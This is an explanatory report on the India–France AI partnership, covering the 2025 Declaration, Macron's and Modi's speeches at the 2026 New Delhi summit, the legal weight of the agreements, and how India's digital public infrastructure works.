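# The India–France partnership on sovereign and inclusive AI

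## What led France and India to work together on AI?

On 19 February 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron told the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) hosted by India in New Delhi, that France and India shared a vision of "sovereign AI" and would help to shape the technology's future together. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and control without depending wholly on foreign suppliers, though people disagree about which parts have to be domestic. Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that France would continue to "shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India. The article presents the speech as a promise to build a joint "framework" for AI, though Macron does not use that word in the quoted remarks. The two governments had written of a framework a year earlier, in their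 Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of 12 February 2025.

### Language models, GPUs and compute

Much of the cooperation concerns language models, AI systems trained on text to interpret and produce language. A small language model costs little to run and can fit on a phone, while a large one is more capable but needs a data centre. Developers train and run most models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A country short of GPUs has to rent computing capacity, or "compute", from abroad or rely on models made by others. This is why Macron could tell the summit that chips and GPUs had become a matter of geopolitics, as The Statesman's *'AI for geopolitics'* (2026) reported.

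### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments and a handful of AI companies mainly discussed the catastrophic risks of AI. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, and widened the agenda. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), listed five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main focus of the first summit, became part of the trust theme.

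India's role in the Paris summit grew during the preparations. In July 2024, Amélie de Montchalin, France's representative to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, told an Indian news agency only that France would invite India, ThePrint reported. By 15 January 2025, the French minister Clara Chappaz was telling reporters that India would co-chair the event, according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it.

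Officials from the two countries also co-chaired the summit's working group on governance: Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. The group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It took "governance" to cover voluntary commitments, codes of conduct and open standards as well as regulation, and it mapped the issues that governance should address. It made less progress on the harder question of how different countries' standards and policies could work together, and Singh and Verdier call those discussions "inconclusive" in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group also reviewed existing governance initiatives but did not publish the review, because the rapporteurs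 could not check what each organisation had reported about itself.

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- keeping AI open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation and avoiding market concentration
- steering AI towards good outcomes for work and labour markets
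- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The signatories took on no binding duties. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, including France, India and China, together with the European Union (EU) and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ slightly, with The Wire giving 61 countries. France and India jointly sponsored the text, but the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The British government objected that the text did not go far enough on global governance or national security, while the American Vice President, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech.

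Modi argued in his speech that governance also means access for poorer countries, which lack compute, talent, data and money. According to CoinGeek, he called cooperation with France on AI "a natural progression" from the International Solar Alliance, which the two countries lead together.

### The Declaration of 12 February 2025

The day after the summit, Modi and Macron issued the India–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The Tribune's *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"* describes the text closely, and NewsDrum's *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values* (2025) quotes parts of it.

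The two governments first set out their principles, committing to seek norms and standards for AI that reflect democratic values and affirming that international law and human rights must be respected. They want AI to serve the public interest without causing discrimination or spreading misinformation. They favour free and open resources, so that control of the technology does not concentrate in a few hands, and they want generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) to support linguistic and cultural diversity.

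The Declaration then turns to what the two countries intend to do together:

- foster industrial partnerships, for example in electronic components or compute
- deepen joint research on large language models that are open, freely reusable and trained to support the two countries' languages
- support academic research on the social consequences of AI
- encourage civil society initiatives and exchanges among entrepreneurs, researchers and public bodies
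- cooperate more closely on child safety online
- develop common resources for "digital public infrastructure" for AI, meaning shared systems on which public bodies and companies can build services.

Neither account mentions a budget, deadline or responsible agency for any of these items. The governments use the word "framework" twice, once for the design of AI in the public interest and once for its governance, without specifying whether they mean a law, a technical standard or a set of guidelines. They also tie the design of AI to "applicable legal frameworks" on intellectual property, privacy and personal data. The natural reading is that each country keeps its own laws under the Declaration. A year later, International Affairs Review's *Strengthening Indo-French Cooperation in IMEC Trade Connectivity and Artificial Intelligence* was still urging the two countries to turn their communiqués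 on AI into tangible results.

It is unclear whether a second document exists. In their joint statement on the visit, published on the Indian prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2025), the leaders said they had launched an "India-France Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence". The official list of ten outcomes from the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) includes the Declaration but no such roadmap. "Roadmap" was most likely a loose description of the Declaration and the smaller agreements around it. One of these was a letter of intent between India's Department of Science and Technology and Inria, the French national institute for digital science, to set up a joint centre for the digital sciences. Another gave ten Indian start-ups places at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, where they began a four-month programme in May 2025. The two governments later built their Innovation Roadmap of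 June 2026 on the Declaration, according to PMIndia.

### The AI policy roundtables

Officials and outside experts from both countries met twice around the time of the summit to compare positions. The organisers included the office of Ajay Sood, India's Principal Scientific Adviser. The first meeting was a closed-door roundtable at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on 25 January 2025. Singh co-chaired it with Marc Lamy, France's consul general in the city, and people from the French technology firms Atos-Eviden and Sopra Steria and the Indian industry body NASSCOM took part. Verdier and Amit Shukla of India's Ministry of External Affairs chaired the second roundtable, an official side event of the Paris summit, at the university Sciences Po on 10 February.

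*India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, lists eighteen points of discussion, but each session was scheduled for ninety minutes, so few of them can have received much time. Participants named energy and health as priority sectors. They wanted language models that serve the many languages of India and France, and they discussed the labour of the people, many of them in India, who label AI training data. Several speakers proposed treating AI itself as digital public infrastructure, combining India's experience with identity and payment systems and France's experience with data protection. Some also supported a "techno-legal" approach to regulation, in which developers build legal requirements into the design of a system. Participants acknowledged that no structured mechanism yet exists to settle disputes over cross-border data.

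Participants disagreed about sovereign models. Some saw national models as a natural step towards strategic autonomy, and some defended data residency rules, which keep data inside the country, for reasons of security and economic resilience. Others warned that such efforts could fragment AI development and create barriers to collaboration. The Office does not attribute these views to anyone, so members of the same delegation may have disagreed as much as the two delegations did. Either way, the tension between the partnership's promises of sovereignty and openness was there from the start.

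### Why each government wanted the partnership

France and India chose to work together on AI largely because they already trusted each other in fields where a foreign supplier can badly harm a country by cutting it off. They launched their strategic partnership on 26 January 1998. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *India-France Bilateral Brief* describes it as India's first with a Western country and France's first outside the EU. When India tested nuclear weapons a few months later, France was the only Western country to refuse American requests for sanctions, and the German Marshall Fund's *The Europe-India Briefing* (2026) traces much of India's confidence in France to that refusal.

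Defence became the centre of the relationship. India is now the largest buyer of French defence equipment, and France is India's second-largest supplier after Russia. France had delivered 36 Rafale fighter aircraft by 2022, and in April 2025 India agreed to buy 26 of the naval version. In January 2025, the Indian Navy commissioned the last of six Scorpene submarines built in India to a French design. The two countries' space agencies have worked together for over fifty years, and the governments are cooperating on a planned nuclear power plant at Jaitapur in western India.

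Strategic autonomy links these fields to AI. Both governments take it to mean keeping their dependence on others under control, rather than becoming self-sufficient. Montchalin was already applying it to AI in July 2024, when she said the two countries wanted to keep control of their technologies. Macron was blunter in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. He said France, India and Europe did not want to be "totally dependent" on American and Chinese models, and conceded that France and India might be lagging behind both, according to Lokmat Times' *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026). Fondation France-Asie adds the legal argument that technology moves much faster than law, so whoever designs the models in effect sets the rules.

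Strained relations with Washington gave both countries more reason to work together. Revue Conflits' *Strengthening of India-France Relations Ties in a Tumultuous World* points to French quarrels with the United States over tariffs and Greenland, and to cooler relations between India and the United States under President Trump. The two countries drew different conclusions from these strains. French officials told the German Marshall Fund that they had expected India to turn to France more than it did. India wants European partners in addition to the United States rather than as a replacement. France belongs to NATO and the EU, while India joins no alliances.

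The two countries also had a commercial motive, which was probably stronger for France. Trade between them came to €12.67 billion in 2024–25, which put France behind the Netherlands and Germany among India's trading partners in the EU. France supplied only 1.61 per cent of the foreign direct investment that India received between April 2000 and March 2025. As India builds more of its own weapons and buys from more countries, French policymakers want the relationship to rest on more than defence, and AI is one of the fields they have picked. India gains a partner with strong research, a route into the European market for its start-ups, and support for its claim to speak on AI for poorer countries. The diplomatic calendar also helped. Holzbauer (2026) notes that in 2026 France held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies while India held that of the BRICS group of emerging economies.

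The EU negotiates trade agreements for all its members, so France could not offer India a trade deal of its own. At a summit on 27 January 2026, three weeks before Macron's visit, India and the EU announced a free-trade agreement and a joint agenda to 2030 that includes technology. India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to the "signing" of the agreement that day. In their joint statement of February 2026, published by PMIndia (2026), Modi and Macron welcomed only the conclusion of the negotiations, which is the more careful description. The deal improved conditions for cooperation on AI, but the French think tank Ifri (2026) considers the wider rapprochement fragile because India still depends on Russia for defence and gives the United States a central place in its foreign policy.

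### Timeline to 16 February 2026

- **26 January 1998:** India and France launch their strategic partnership.
- **June 2020:** Canada and France lead the launch of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on responsible AI. India is a founding member, as Panwar (2025), in *PM Modi at AI Summit 2025*, notes.
- **July 2023:** Modi and Macron adopt Horizon 2047, a plan for the next 25 years of the relationship.
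- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** South Korea hosts the second in Seoul.
- **25 January 2025:** The first India–France AI policy roundtable meets in Bengaluru.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France and India co-chair the AI Action Summit in Paris. The second roundtable meets on the first day.
- **12 February 2025:** The two leaders issue the Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.
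- **January 2026:** Jitin Prasada, India's junior minister for information technology, attends a preparatory event for the New Delhi summit in Paris and meets Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI.
- **27 January 2026:** India and the EU announce the conclusion of their trade negotiations.
- **16 February 2026:** The AI Impact Summit opens in New Delhi, a day before Macron's official visit begins.

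## What did Macron say in New Delhi, and what had the two governments agreed?

Macron addressed the summit on 19 February 2026, the last day of his visit, after he and Modi had finished their bilateral business. They had met in Mumbai on 17 February and raised the relationship to its present rank of "Special Global Strategic Partnership". Their joint statement appeared on Modi's website early the next morning. On 18 February Macron helped open a campus for AI in health at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a public hospital and medical university in New Delhi. The speech therefore added few commitments and mainly explained the reasoning behind the partnership. Several Indian newspapers reported it as a promise to build a "framework" for AI, which appears nowhere in the documents of the visit.

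### Macron's speech

Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) provides a software-generated transcript of the roughly 17-minute speech. The transcript has gaps and obvious errors, such as "MIPAL" for Mistral, the French developer of large language models. News reports help to correct some passages. An official text from the Élysée, the French president's office, would settle the others, but none seems to be readily available.

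Macron began by telling the story of a Mumbai street vendor who, ten years earlier, could not open a bank account because he had no address or papers. The vendor now accepts free, instant payments on his phone from anyone in the country. Macron called this "a civilization story" as well as a tech story, and credited India's public digital systems for identity, payments and health, known together as India Stack. He did not name the vendor, who is probably a hypothetical example.

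He then recalled that at the Paris summit, a year earlier, France and India had presented AI as a way to help people innovate faster in health care, energy, transport, agriculture and public services. But the situation had started to change, he said. The United States had announced Stargate, a very large private programme of data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that competed with the best American ones. Both events date from January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Macron said AI had become "a major field of strategic competition", and the big technology companies, many of them represented in the room, had grown even bigger.

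Macron answered that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", using "fatality" in the sense of the French *fatalité*, something inevitable. He meant that no country is bound to dominate AI, and that France and India should together take a path of "innovation, independence, and strategic autonomy". In *Macron*, an article for the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, Masciaga likewise interpreted the speech as an attempt to describe a future in which American and Chinese hegemony faces a rival model. Macron was still open to cooperation with American language models, as long as it rested on mutual respect and independence.

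#### Two paths to independence

The longest part of the speech compared what India and Europe had done. Macron went through models, infrastructure, talent, capital and adoption.

Macron said that India had made a "deliberate sovereign choice" to build small models, each for a particular task and able to run on a smartphone, while offering its start-ups cheap access to GPUs. Europe had invested in large language models, above all Mistral's. He said India chose "granular and smart" and Europe "sovereign and scaled", but both chose independence "and both were right".

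Macron called the two paths complementary without explaining how they would fit together. Two countries can follow different strategies without either one helping the other. He did not say, for instance, whether Indian developers would build their small models from Mistral's large ones, or whether the two countries would train a model jointly, although the Declaration of February 2025 had mentioned joint research on large models. He also compared India with Europe, which left open what France in particular would contribute.

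Macron presented France's low-carbon nuclear electricity as an advantage for building data centres. He praised India's many engineers and France's AI start-ups, and argued that "the smartest AI is not the most expensive", since talented developers and a well-chosen goal matter more than money. He also mentioned quantum computing, which France is pursuing through several companies and competing technologies.

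Macron thought India was furthest ahead in adoption. His examples were services for farmers in their own dialects, travel advice for pilgrims and AI diagnostics for rural clinics, all running on India's public digital systems. He gave figures for how many people these services are meant to reach, but none for how well they work. At AIIMS the day before, according to Open Magazine (2026), he had said that wide use was one of the only ways to avoid "a well-known paradox" in which people admire AI as an innovation but see no real effect from it. He was probably thinking of the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

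Macron also defended Europe briefly against the charge that it cares only about regulation, calling it a "safe space" for innovation and investment.

#### The shared vision and the joint projects

Macron then said that France and India share a common vision of "a sovereign AI used to protect our planet and to foster prosperity for all". He described sovereign AI by its purpose and did not say which parts a country has to own or make at home, which is disputed.

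He illustrated the vision with projects in three fields:

- **Health.** Sorbonne University, the Paris Brain Institute and AIIMS had launched an Indo-French institute for AI in health. A second partnership, with St. John's Research Institute in Bengaluru, would use AI to change hospital administration. The French partner appears in the transcript as "ASH" and is most likely the Paris start-up H, whose name sounds like that in French.
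- **Language.** France and India had jointly launched Current AI, a partnership from the Paris summit that funds AI in the public interest. Macron announced an open hardware tool for translation into Indian languages and dialects.
- **Sustainability.** The Coalition for Sustainable AI now had more than 200 supporters. France, India and UNESCO were launching an international challenge for sustainable AI models that day.

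Macron then extended the argument to Africa, whose population he expected to double in 25 years. AI would be a main theme of the Africa Forward Summit, which France and Kenya were to host in Nairobi in May 2026. He promised to use France's presidency of the G7 to promote the same inclusive approach and expected India to do the same through BRICS. He also rejected the idea that any country must be just a sales market for foreign AI companies, which would "download their citizens' data". This principle also applies to France's own dealings abroad, since Mistral and other French companies want to sell models in other countries.

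#### Children, and the closing pledge

Macron made protecting children from AI and digital abuse one of France's G7 priorities. France was preparing to ban social networks for children under 15, and he named Greece and Spain among the European countries committed to doing the same. He then told Modi, "I know, Mr. Prime Minister, you will join this club."

India had not announced that it would. In *India AI summit*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Kapoor (2026) writes only that the Indian government was considering restrictions for children. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) describes the passage as a call on countries like India to support such measures, which is the safer interpretation.

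In the final minutes of his speech, Macron pledged to "continue to shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India. He said this required practical projects to make AI more sustainable and accessible, targeted funding, rules against abuse, and strong partnerships. His example of a partnership was between India and the United Arab Emirates, which had just announced a joint supercomputing cluster, shared data centres and an "innovation corridor". India would supply engineers and low-cost models, and the Gulf would supply capital and infrastructure. The Emirates had also committed billions of euros to innovation and data centres in France, an arrangement Macron described as "intelligent convergence" rather than "dependency".

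It is unclear which kinds of foreign dependence Macron would accept. A country that relies on foreign capital for its data centres is exposed to its investors' decisions, much as a country that relies on foreign models is exposed to its suppliers' decisions. The difference may be that France can choose among many investors but buys its most advanced chips from very few companies. Macron did not make that argument or offer another criterion.

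He ended by returning to the vendor. Ten years ago, he said, the world told India that it could not bring 1.4 billion people into the digital economy, and India proved the world wrong. He added that some people now say a country needs $400 billion to compete in AI. Macron conceded that money matters but thought that results for the population matter more. He concluded that the future of AI would belong to those who combine "innovation and responsibility, technology with humanity", and that France and India would help to shape it together.

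### What Modi said

Modi spoke after Macron and did not mention France. PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives the text. He compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or help depending on how people direct it, and to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He then presented India's vision for AI under the acronym MANAV, which means "human":

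- **M**oral and ethical systems: developers should build AI on ethical guidelines.
- **A**ccountable governance: rules should be transparent and oversight robust.
- **N**ational sovereignty: data belongs to those who generate it.
- **A**ccessible and inclusive: AI should be a "multiplier" and not a monopoly.
- **V**alid and legitimate: AI must be lawful and verifiable.

Modi also called for global standards, including labels and watermarks identifying AI-generated content, similar to nutrition labels on food. He wanted AI to be "child-safe and family-guided" but did not take up Macron's suggestion of an age limit. He said that India sees "fortune" in AI, not fear, welcomed the models and apps that three Indian companies launched during the summit, and invited developers to design their products in India and deliver them to the world.

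The two leaders agreed on much, especially access for poorer countries and control over data, but they differed in emphasis on sovereignty. Macron used the word mainly to mean having one's own models, computing capacity and engineers, while in MANAV it concerns data. It is unclear whether "those who generate" the data are individuals, companies or the nation as a whole, and each reading would lead to a different law.

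Modi and Macron also differed on openness. Modi criticised countries and companies that regard AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. He said India believes that AI benefits the world only when people share it, because millions of young people can make open code safer and better. Macron spoke of open systems too, but described AI as a strategic contest and said little about publishing models or code.

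Modi spoke again the same day at a session for leaders. He made three suggestions for the ethical use of AI, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). First, developers should respect data sovereignty in training and draw on a "trusted global data framework", since unreliable data produces unreliable results. Second, AI platforms should make their safety rules visible and open to checking, like a "glass box" instead of a "black box". Third, people should give AI clear human values. He illustrated this with the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources. Modi did not say who would run the data framework or inspect the safety rules.

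### Where the word "framework" came from

The word "framework" does not occur in the transcript of Macron's speech. Reports that he promised one probably come from the Indian news agency PTI, whose account appeared in ThePrint's *'Technology with humanity'* (2026). PTI's first sentence paraphrases Macron as saying that the two countries will work together to "build a framework for artificial intelligence" in which innovation goes with responsibility, and technology with humanity. The second half of that sentence closely follows Macron's closing lines, which PTI quotes further down. The reporter seems to have turned "help to shape this future together" into "build a framework".

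The paraphrase then took several forms:

- Rediff told readers that the two countries were developing a "groundbreaking artificial intelligence framework".
- Telangana Today's *Macron calls for inclusive AI future at New Delhi summit* (2026) had Macron calling for an inclusive and responsible framework, without making it a joint Franco-Indian project.
- The Tribune's *Emmanuel Macron pitches India-France partnership for responsible AI* reported him as saying that the Indian and European approaches could together offer a "balanced global framework".

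The first claim is about something the two governments are building, the second is an appeal, and the third is a result that was hoped for from strategies India and Europe were already following. The Tribune is also the least reliable source for Macron's words, because it attributes to him a sentence about "financial access for millions" that is not in the transcript.

Macron is unlikely to have used the word "framework" in a passage missing from the transcript. None of these reports puts it in a direct quotation, although their writers had every reason to quote a promise of that kind. PTI's version does help correct the transcript, which has Macron urging the audience to focus on "bridging racism dividing". PTI has "bridging rather than dividing", which is evidently correct.

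The word "framework" was also in wide use at the time. The two governments had written it into their 2025 Declaration, Modi used it for data on the day of the speech, and Kapoor called MANAV a framework although Modi had called it a vision. France and India had not agreed in February to negotiate common rules for AI, though readers who saw the headlines could easily have assumed that they were doing so. The Week's *Modi and Macron play nice in Nice* (2026) reports that the two leaders created a Joint AI Working Group on AI governance in June 2026. That group comes closer to what the headlines suggested than anything in the speech.

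### The joint statement

The joint statement of the visit (PMINDIA, 2026) runs to several thousand words, mostly on defence, energy, trade and world affairs, with one paragraph on AI. In that paragraph, Macron congratulated Modi on the summit, and the two leaders recalled their 2025 Declaration and committed to "secure and trustworthy AI" that serves people, the public interest and the planet. They also affirmed that "democratizing AI resources through openness" and narrowing the global AI divide are important principles. The paragraph also mentions France's work as co-chair of the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency.

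The statement leaves out much of the speech. It does not use the phrase "sovereign AI", although the leaders said that the upgraded partnership would reinforce both countries' "sovereignty and decision-making autonomy" in general. It does not mention children's safety online, the translation tool or the challenge with UNESCO. The word "framework" appears several times, including in passages on defence, cyberspace and biodiversity, but never about AI.

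The joint statement omits a programme that Macron mentioned at the press conference in Mumbai on 17 February. Outlook Business' *French President Macron Attends Joint Press-Meet Before AI Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we have a program" for the two countries to cooperate on data centres, computing power and the development of large language models. He may have meant the Declaration of 2025, which covers both compute and language models. If he meant something newer, the governments did not disclose it in the documents of the visit.

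The more practical references to AI are in other parts of the statement, mainly those on science and health. The leaders:

- looked forward to the launch of the research centre for AI in health at AIIMS
- welcomed the announcement of a binational centre for digital science in India, run by the French institute Inria and India's Department of Science and Technology (DST)
- called for "early finalization" of a joint call for research projects in AI and applied mathematics by DST and the French National Research Agency (ANR)
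- welcomed a partnership between the Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to French health data, and the Indian Council of Medical Research
- noted that officials had identified joint projects in third countries of the Indo-Pacific, including some on digital public infrastructure.

The call for research projects is the item most likely to lead to grants that scientists can apply for. But the leaders gave no amount or date, and the word "finalization" implies that officials had not yet agreed on the terms.

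### The 21 outcomes

The Indian government also published a list of 21 outcomes on the PMINDIA website. India's foreign ministry was evidently referring to this list when it posted that the visit had "more than 20 outcomes", as News On AIR's *French President Emmanuel Macron departs from India* (2026) reported. The outcomes vary widely, and include a change of diplomatic rank, the inauguration of a helicopter assembly line, a joint venture to make missiles and an amendment to a tax treaty. Five are letters of intent and two are declarations of intent, so in a third of the cases the parties had only stated an intention.

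Only one outcome, the centre at AIIMS, has "AI" in its title. The table also includes five others that could support AI work because they concern digital science, research or start-ups. The list gives no budget or deadline for any of them.

| Instrument | Outcome | Who is bound | Budget | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Indo-French Centre for AI in Health, New Delhi | Nobody through the launch itself. AIIMS, Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute are the partners. | None given | None given |
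| Launch | India–France Year of Innovation, with AI among its themes | Nobody. The two governments sponsor it. | None given | Ends with 2026 |
| Launch | India–France Innovation Network, a digital network of start-ups, businesses and incubators | Nobody | None given | None given |
| Joint declaration of intent | Indo-French Centre for Digital Sciences and Technology | DST and Inria, which declare a shared intention | None given | None given |
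| Letter of intent | Cooperation between start-up ecosystems | T-Hub, an incubator in Hyderabad, and Nord France Invest, a regional investment agency. The two states are not parties. | None given | None given |
| Memorandum of understanding | Scientific collaboration, in renewal of an earlier memorandum | DST and France's national research centre, CNRS, to the extent that its clauses create duties | None given | None given |

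The leaders' public remarks made some of these outcomes sound more advanced than they were. In his press statement of 17 February, published by PMINDIA (2026), Modi said that "we are launching" three centres, for digital science, aeronautical skills and AI in health. The health centre opened the next day, but the list has only a joint declaration of intent "on establishing" a digital science centre and a letter of intent for the aeronautics centre.

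The digital science centre also shows how slowly a project can move from one document to the next. DST and Inria signed a letter of intent for a joint centre in February 2025 and a declaration of intent a year later. Going by the titles, the second document is no stronger than the first, although the parties may have agreed on more details in between.

The two governments also agreed to set up a Joint Advanced Technology Development Group, which will look for emerging technologies they could develop together to keep a military edge and make their supply chains less vulnerable. AI would be an obvious candidate, but the leaders did not mention it in connection with the group.

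### What legal force do these documents have?

A document is binding in international law if the parties meant it to create legal obligations, regardless of its title. The main evidence of their intent is the wording and the circumstances. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Neither France nor India has joined the Convention, but lawyers generally regard its definition as reflecting customary law, which applies to both.

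The International Court of Justice has twice had to decide whether informal-looking texts were binding. In 1978, in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean Sea, it accepted that a joint communiqué could in principle be an international agreement, but found that this one contained no commitment to bring the dispute before the Court. In 1994, it held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain because the ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted.

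By this standard, the AI paragraph of the February statement is almost certainly not binding. Modi and Macron "expressed their commitment" to trustworthy AI and "affirmed" principles. They named no act that either country must perform for the other, so a court would have nothing to enforce. The same goes for the "call" for an early agreement on research funding. The paragraph still has diplomatic weight, because each government can quote it to the other, and officials can cite it when they ask their finance ministries for money.

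The other instruments work as follows:

- **A launch or inauguration** is an event and creates no obligations by itself. Any legal duties come from the agreements behind it. For the centre at AIIMS, these would be agreements among the hospital and its French partners on matters such as staff, costs, patient data and ownership of results.
- **A letter or declaration of intent** records that the parties want to do something and expect to negotiate the details later. Normally, a party that changes its mind does not break the law. The document is useful mainly because it gives officials a mandate to continue.
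- **A memorandum of understanding** is harder to classify. Many governments choose this title to show that a text is not binding, but some memoranda contain real obligations on costs, confidentiality or intellectual property. One must read the clauses.

Who signs also matters, because a treaty, as the Convention defines it, is an agreement between states. CNRS and Inria are public research bodies with their own legal identity, and Nord France Invest is a regional agency. When they sign a document with an Indian partner, they do not usually commit the French Republic. If Inria withdrew from the digital science centre, India could complain politically but would probably have no claim against France under international law.

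During the visit, the two governments made no commitment on AI comparable to the amendment to their tax treaty, which takes effect once each country completes its domestic procedures. In France, parliament must authorise the ratification or approval of treaties that alter statute law or commit public money. In India, the government can put a tax treaty into effect through an official notification under its income tax law. Taxpayers can rely on the new terms once these steps are complete.

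In practice, the AI commitments depend on regular political attention. The two leaders created an annual dialogue between their foreign ministers to review the partnership's progress, but they asked the ministers to focus on economic security, global issues and exchanges between people, and did not make AI a priority.

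## How does India's digital public infrastructure work, and is it a model for AI?

Macron praised three of India's digital systems in New Delhi. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that the state matches to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts. The Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA) is a number that links a patient's medical records. These three and some related systems, including one for sharing personal data with consent, make up India Stack.

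The Statesman quotes Macron describing the Stack as open, interoperable and sovereign. The Stack is open in a limited sense. Any approved bank, hospital or start-up can build services using common technical rules that the operators set, but the operators run the core systems and decide who may connect.

India Stack is a good model for delivering AI services to large numbers of people, but a much weaker guide to building the AI, because a language model costs more to run than a payment system and its mistakes are harder to detect.

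### How Aadhaar helps a person open a bank account

Macron's street vendor had no address and no papers, so no bank would take him. With Aadhaar, he could open an account as follows:

1. The vendor goes to an enrolment centre. An operator records his name, date of birth, gender and address, takes his photograph, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. If he has no documents, the head of his family or an approved "introducer" can vouch for him.
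2. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, compares his biometrics with those it already holds. It issues a number only if it finds no match, so that nobody gets two.
3. At the bank, the vendor gives his number and puts a finger on a reader, or types in a code that UIDAI sends to his phone. The bank forwards this to UIDAI, which confirms or rejects the match. If he consents, UIDAI also sends the bank his name, address and photograph.
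4. The bank opens a basic account with no minimum balance. The Indian government began a national drive to open such accounts in August 2014.

Aadhaar only lets people prove who they are. The vendor has an account because the government also pressed banks to accept poor customers.

Macron's dates are a little off. He placed the vendor's troubles "ten years ago", around 2016, but UIDAI issued its billionth number that April, and the drive to open accounts was already well under way. The story better fits 2010, when UIDAI issued its first numbers.

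### What happens when a customer scans a code

Suppose a customer buys tea from the vendor for ₹50 and scans the printed code on his cart.

1. The code contains the vendor's UPI address, which looks like an email address and stands in for his account number. The customer's app reads it, and she enters the amount and her secret PIN.
2. The app sends the request through its partner bank to the UPI switch. This is the central system of the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that banks own.
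3. The switch finds out which bank account belongs to the vendor's address.
4. The switch asks the customer's bank for ₹50. The bank checks her PIN and balance and debits her account.
5. The switch tells the vendor's bank to credit him, and both sides receive a confirmation.

All this takes a few seconds. The two banks settle what they owe each other later, together with all their other payments, through their accounts at the central bank. If the vendor's bank cannot credit him, the customer's bank must refund her.

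The app passes on instructions but never holds the money. The customer and the vendor can therefore use different apps and different banks, whereas a closed electronic wallet works only if both have joined the same company's service. The vendor doesn't need a card terminal. *Payment System Indicators*, from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, lists about 728 million UPI codes in November 2025, though one shop can display several.

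### What a digital health ID does

An ABHA number works like an entry in an index. When a laboratory links a blood test to the patient's number, the result stays on the laboratory's computers. A doctor elsewhere can then find the record and, if the patient agrees, retrieve it. Patients who change hospitals should no longer need to carry papers or repeat tests.

This works only if the laboratory and the doctor both use compatible software. The government can issue an ID in minutes even if neither does, so the number of IDs is a poor measure of how many patients benefit.

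Official figures show the gap, although it is narrowing. By December 2024, India had issued about 690 million IDs, but only 152,544 health facilities used compatible software, according to the Indian government's press office (PIB, 2024). Of these, 21,479 (14 per cent) were private, although private providers deliver most of India's outpatient care. Indian Pharma Post's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission crosses 93.95 crore ABHA IDs* gives a more recent count of 272,000 facilities that had adopted the system, about half of the 533,000 on the national register.

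The number of linked records doubled from 500 million in February 2025 to a billion in May 2026, News On AIR reported. That is only slightly more than one record per ID. Since a regular patient can have many, a large share of IDs probably have none.

Some people may not know they have an ID. In November 2024, a member of parliament, Khalilur Rahaman, asked the government whether people who registered for a COVID-19 vaccine had received one automatically, and whether they had given informed consent. The question appears in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Ayushman Bharat Health Accounts* (2024).

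### Were Macron's figures right?

Macron gave one figure for each system. The first two were about right and the third was far too low.

| System | Macron, February 2026 | Official figure near that date | Latest official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | 1.4 billion identities | 1.439 billion numbers issued, 1.349 billion living holders (28 February 2026) | About 1.34 billion living holders (March 2026) |
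| UPI | 20 billion payments a month | 21.6 billion (December 2025) | 24.72 billion (November 2026) |
| ABHA | 500 million health IDs | 797 million (July 2025) | 964 million (August 2026) |

India has issued 1.4 billion Aadhaar numbers, but slightly fewer living people hold one. UIDAI's *State/UT wise Aadhaar Saturation* (2026) puts living holders at 95.5 per cent of the population. That percentage is partly an estimate. In the state of Telangana, holders come to 104 per cent of the population, probably because the population figures are projections and people move.

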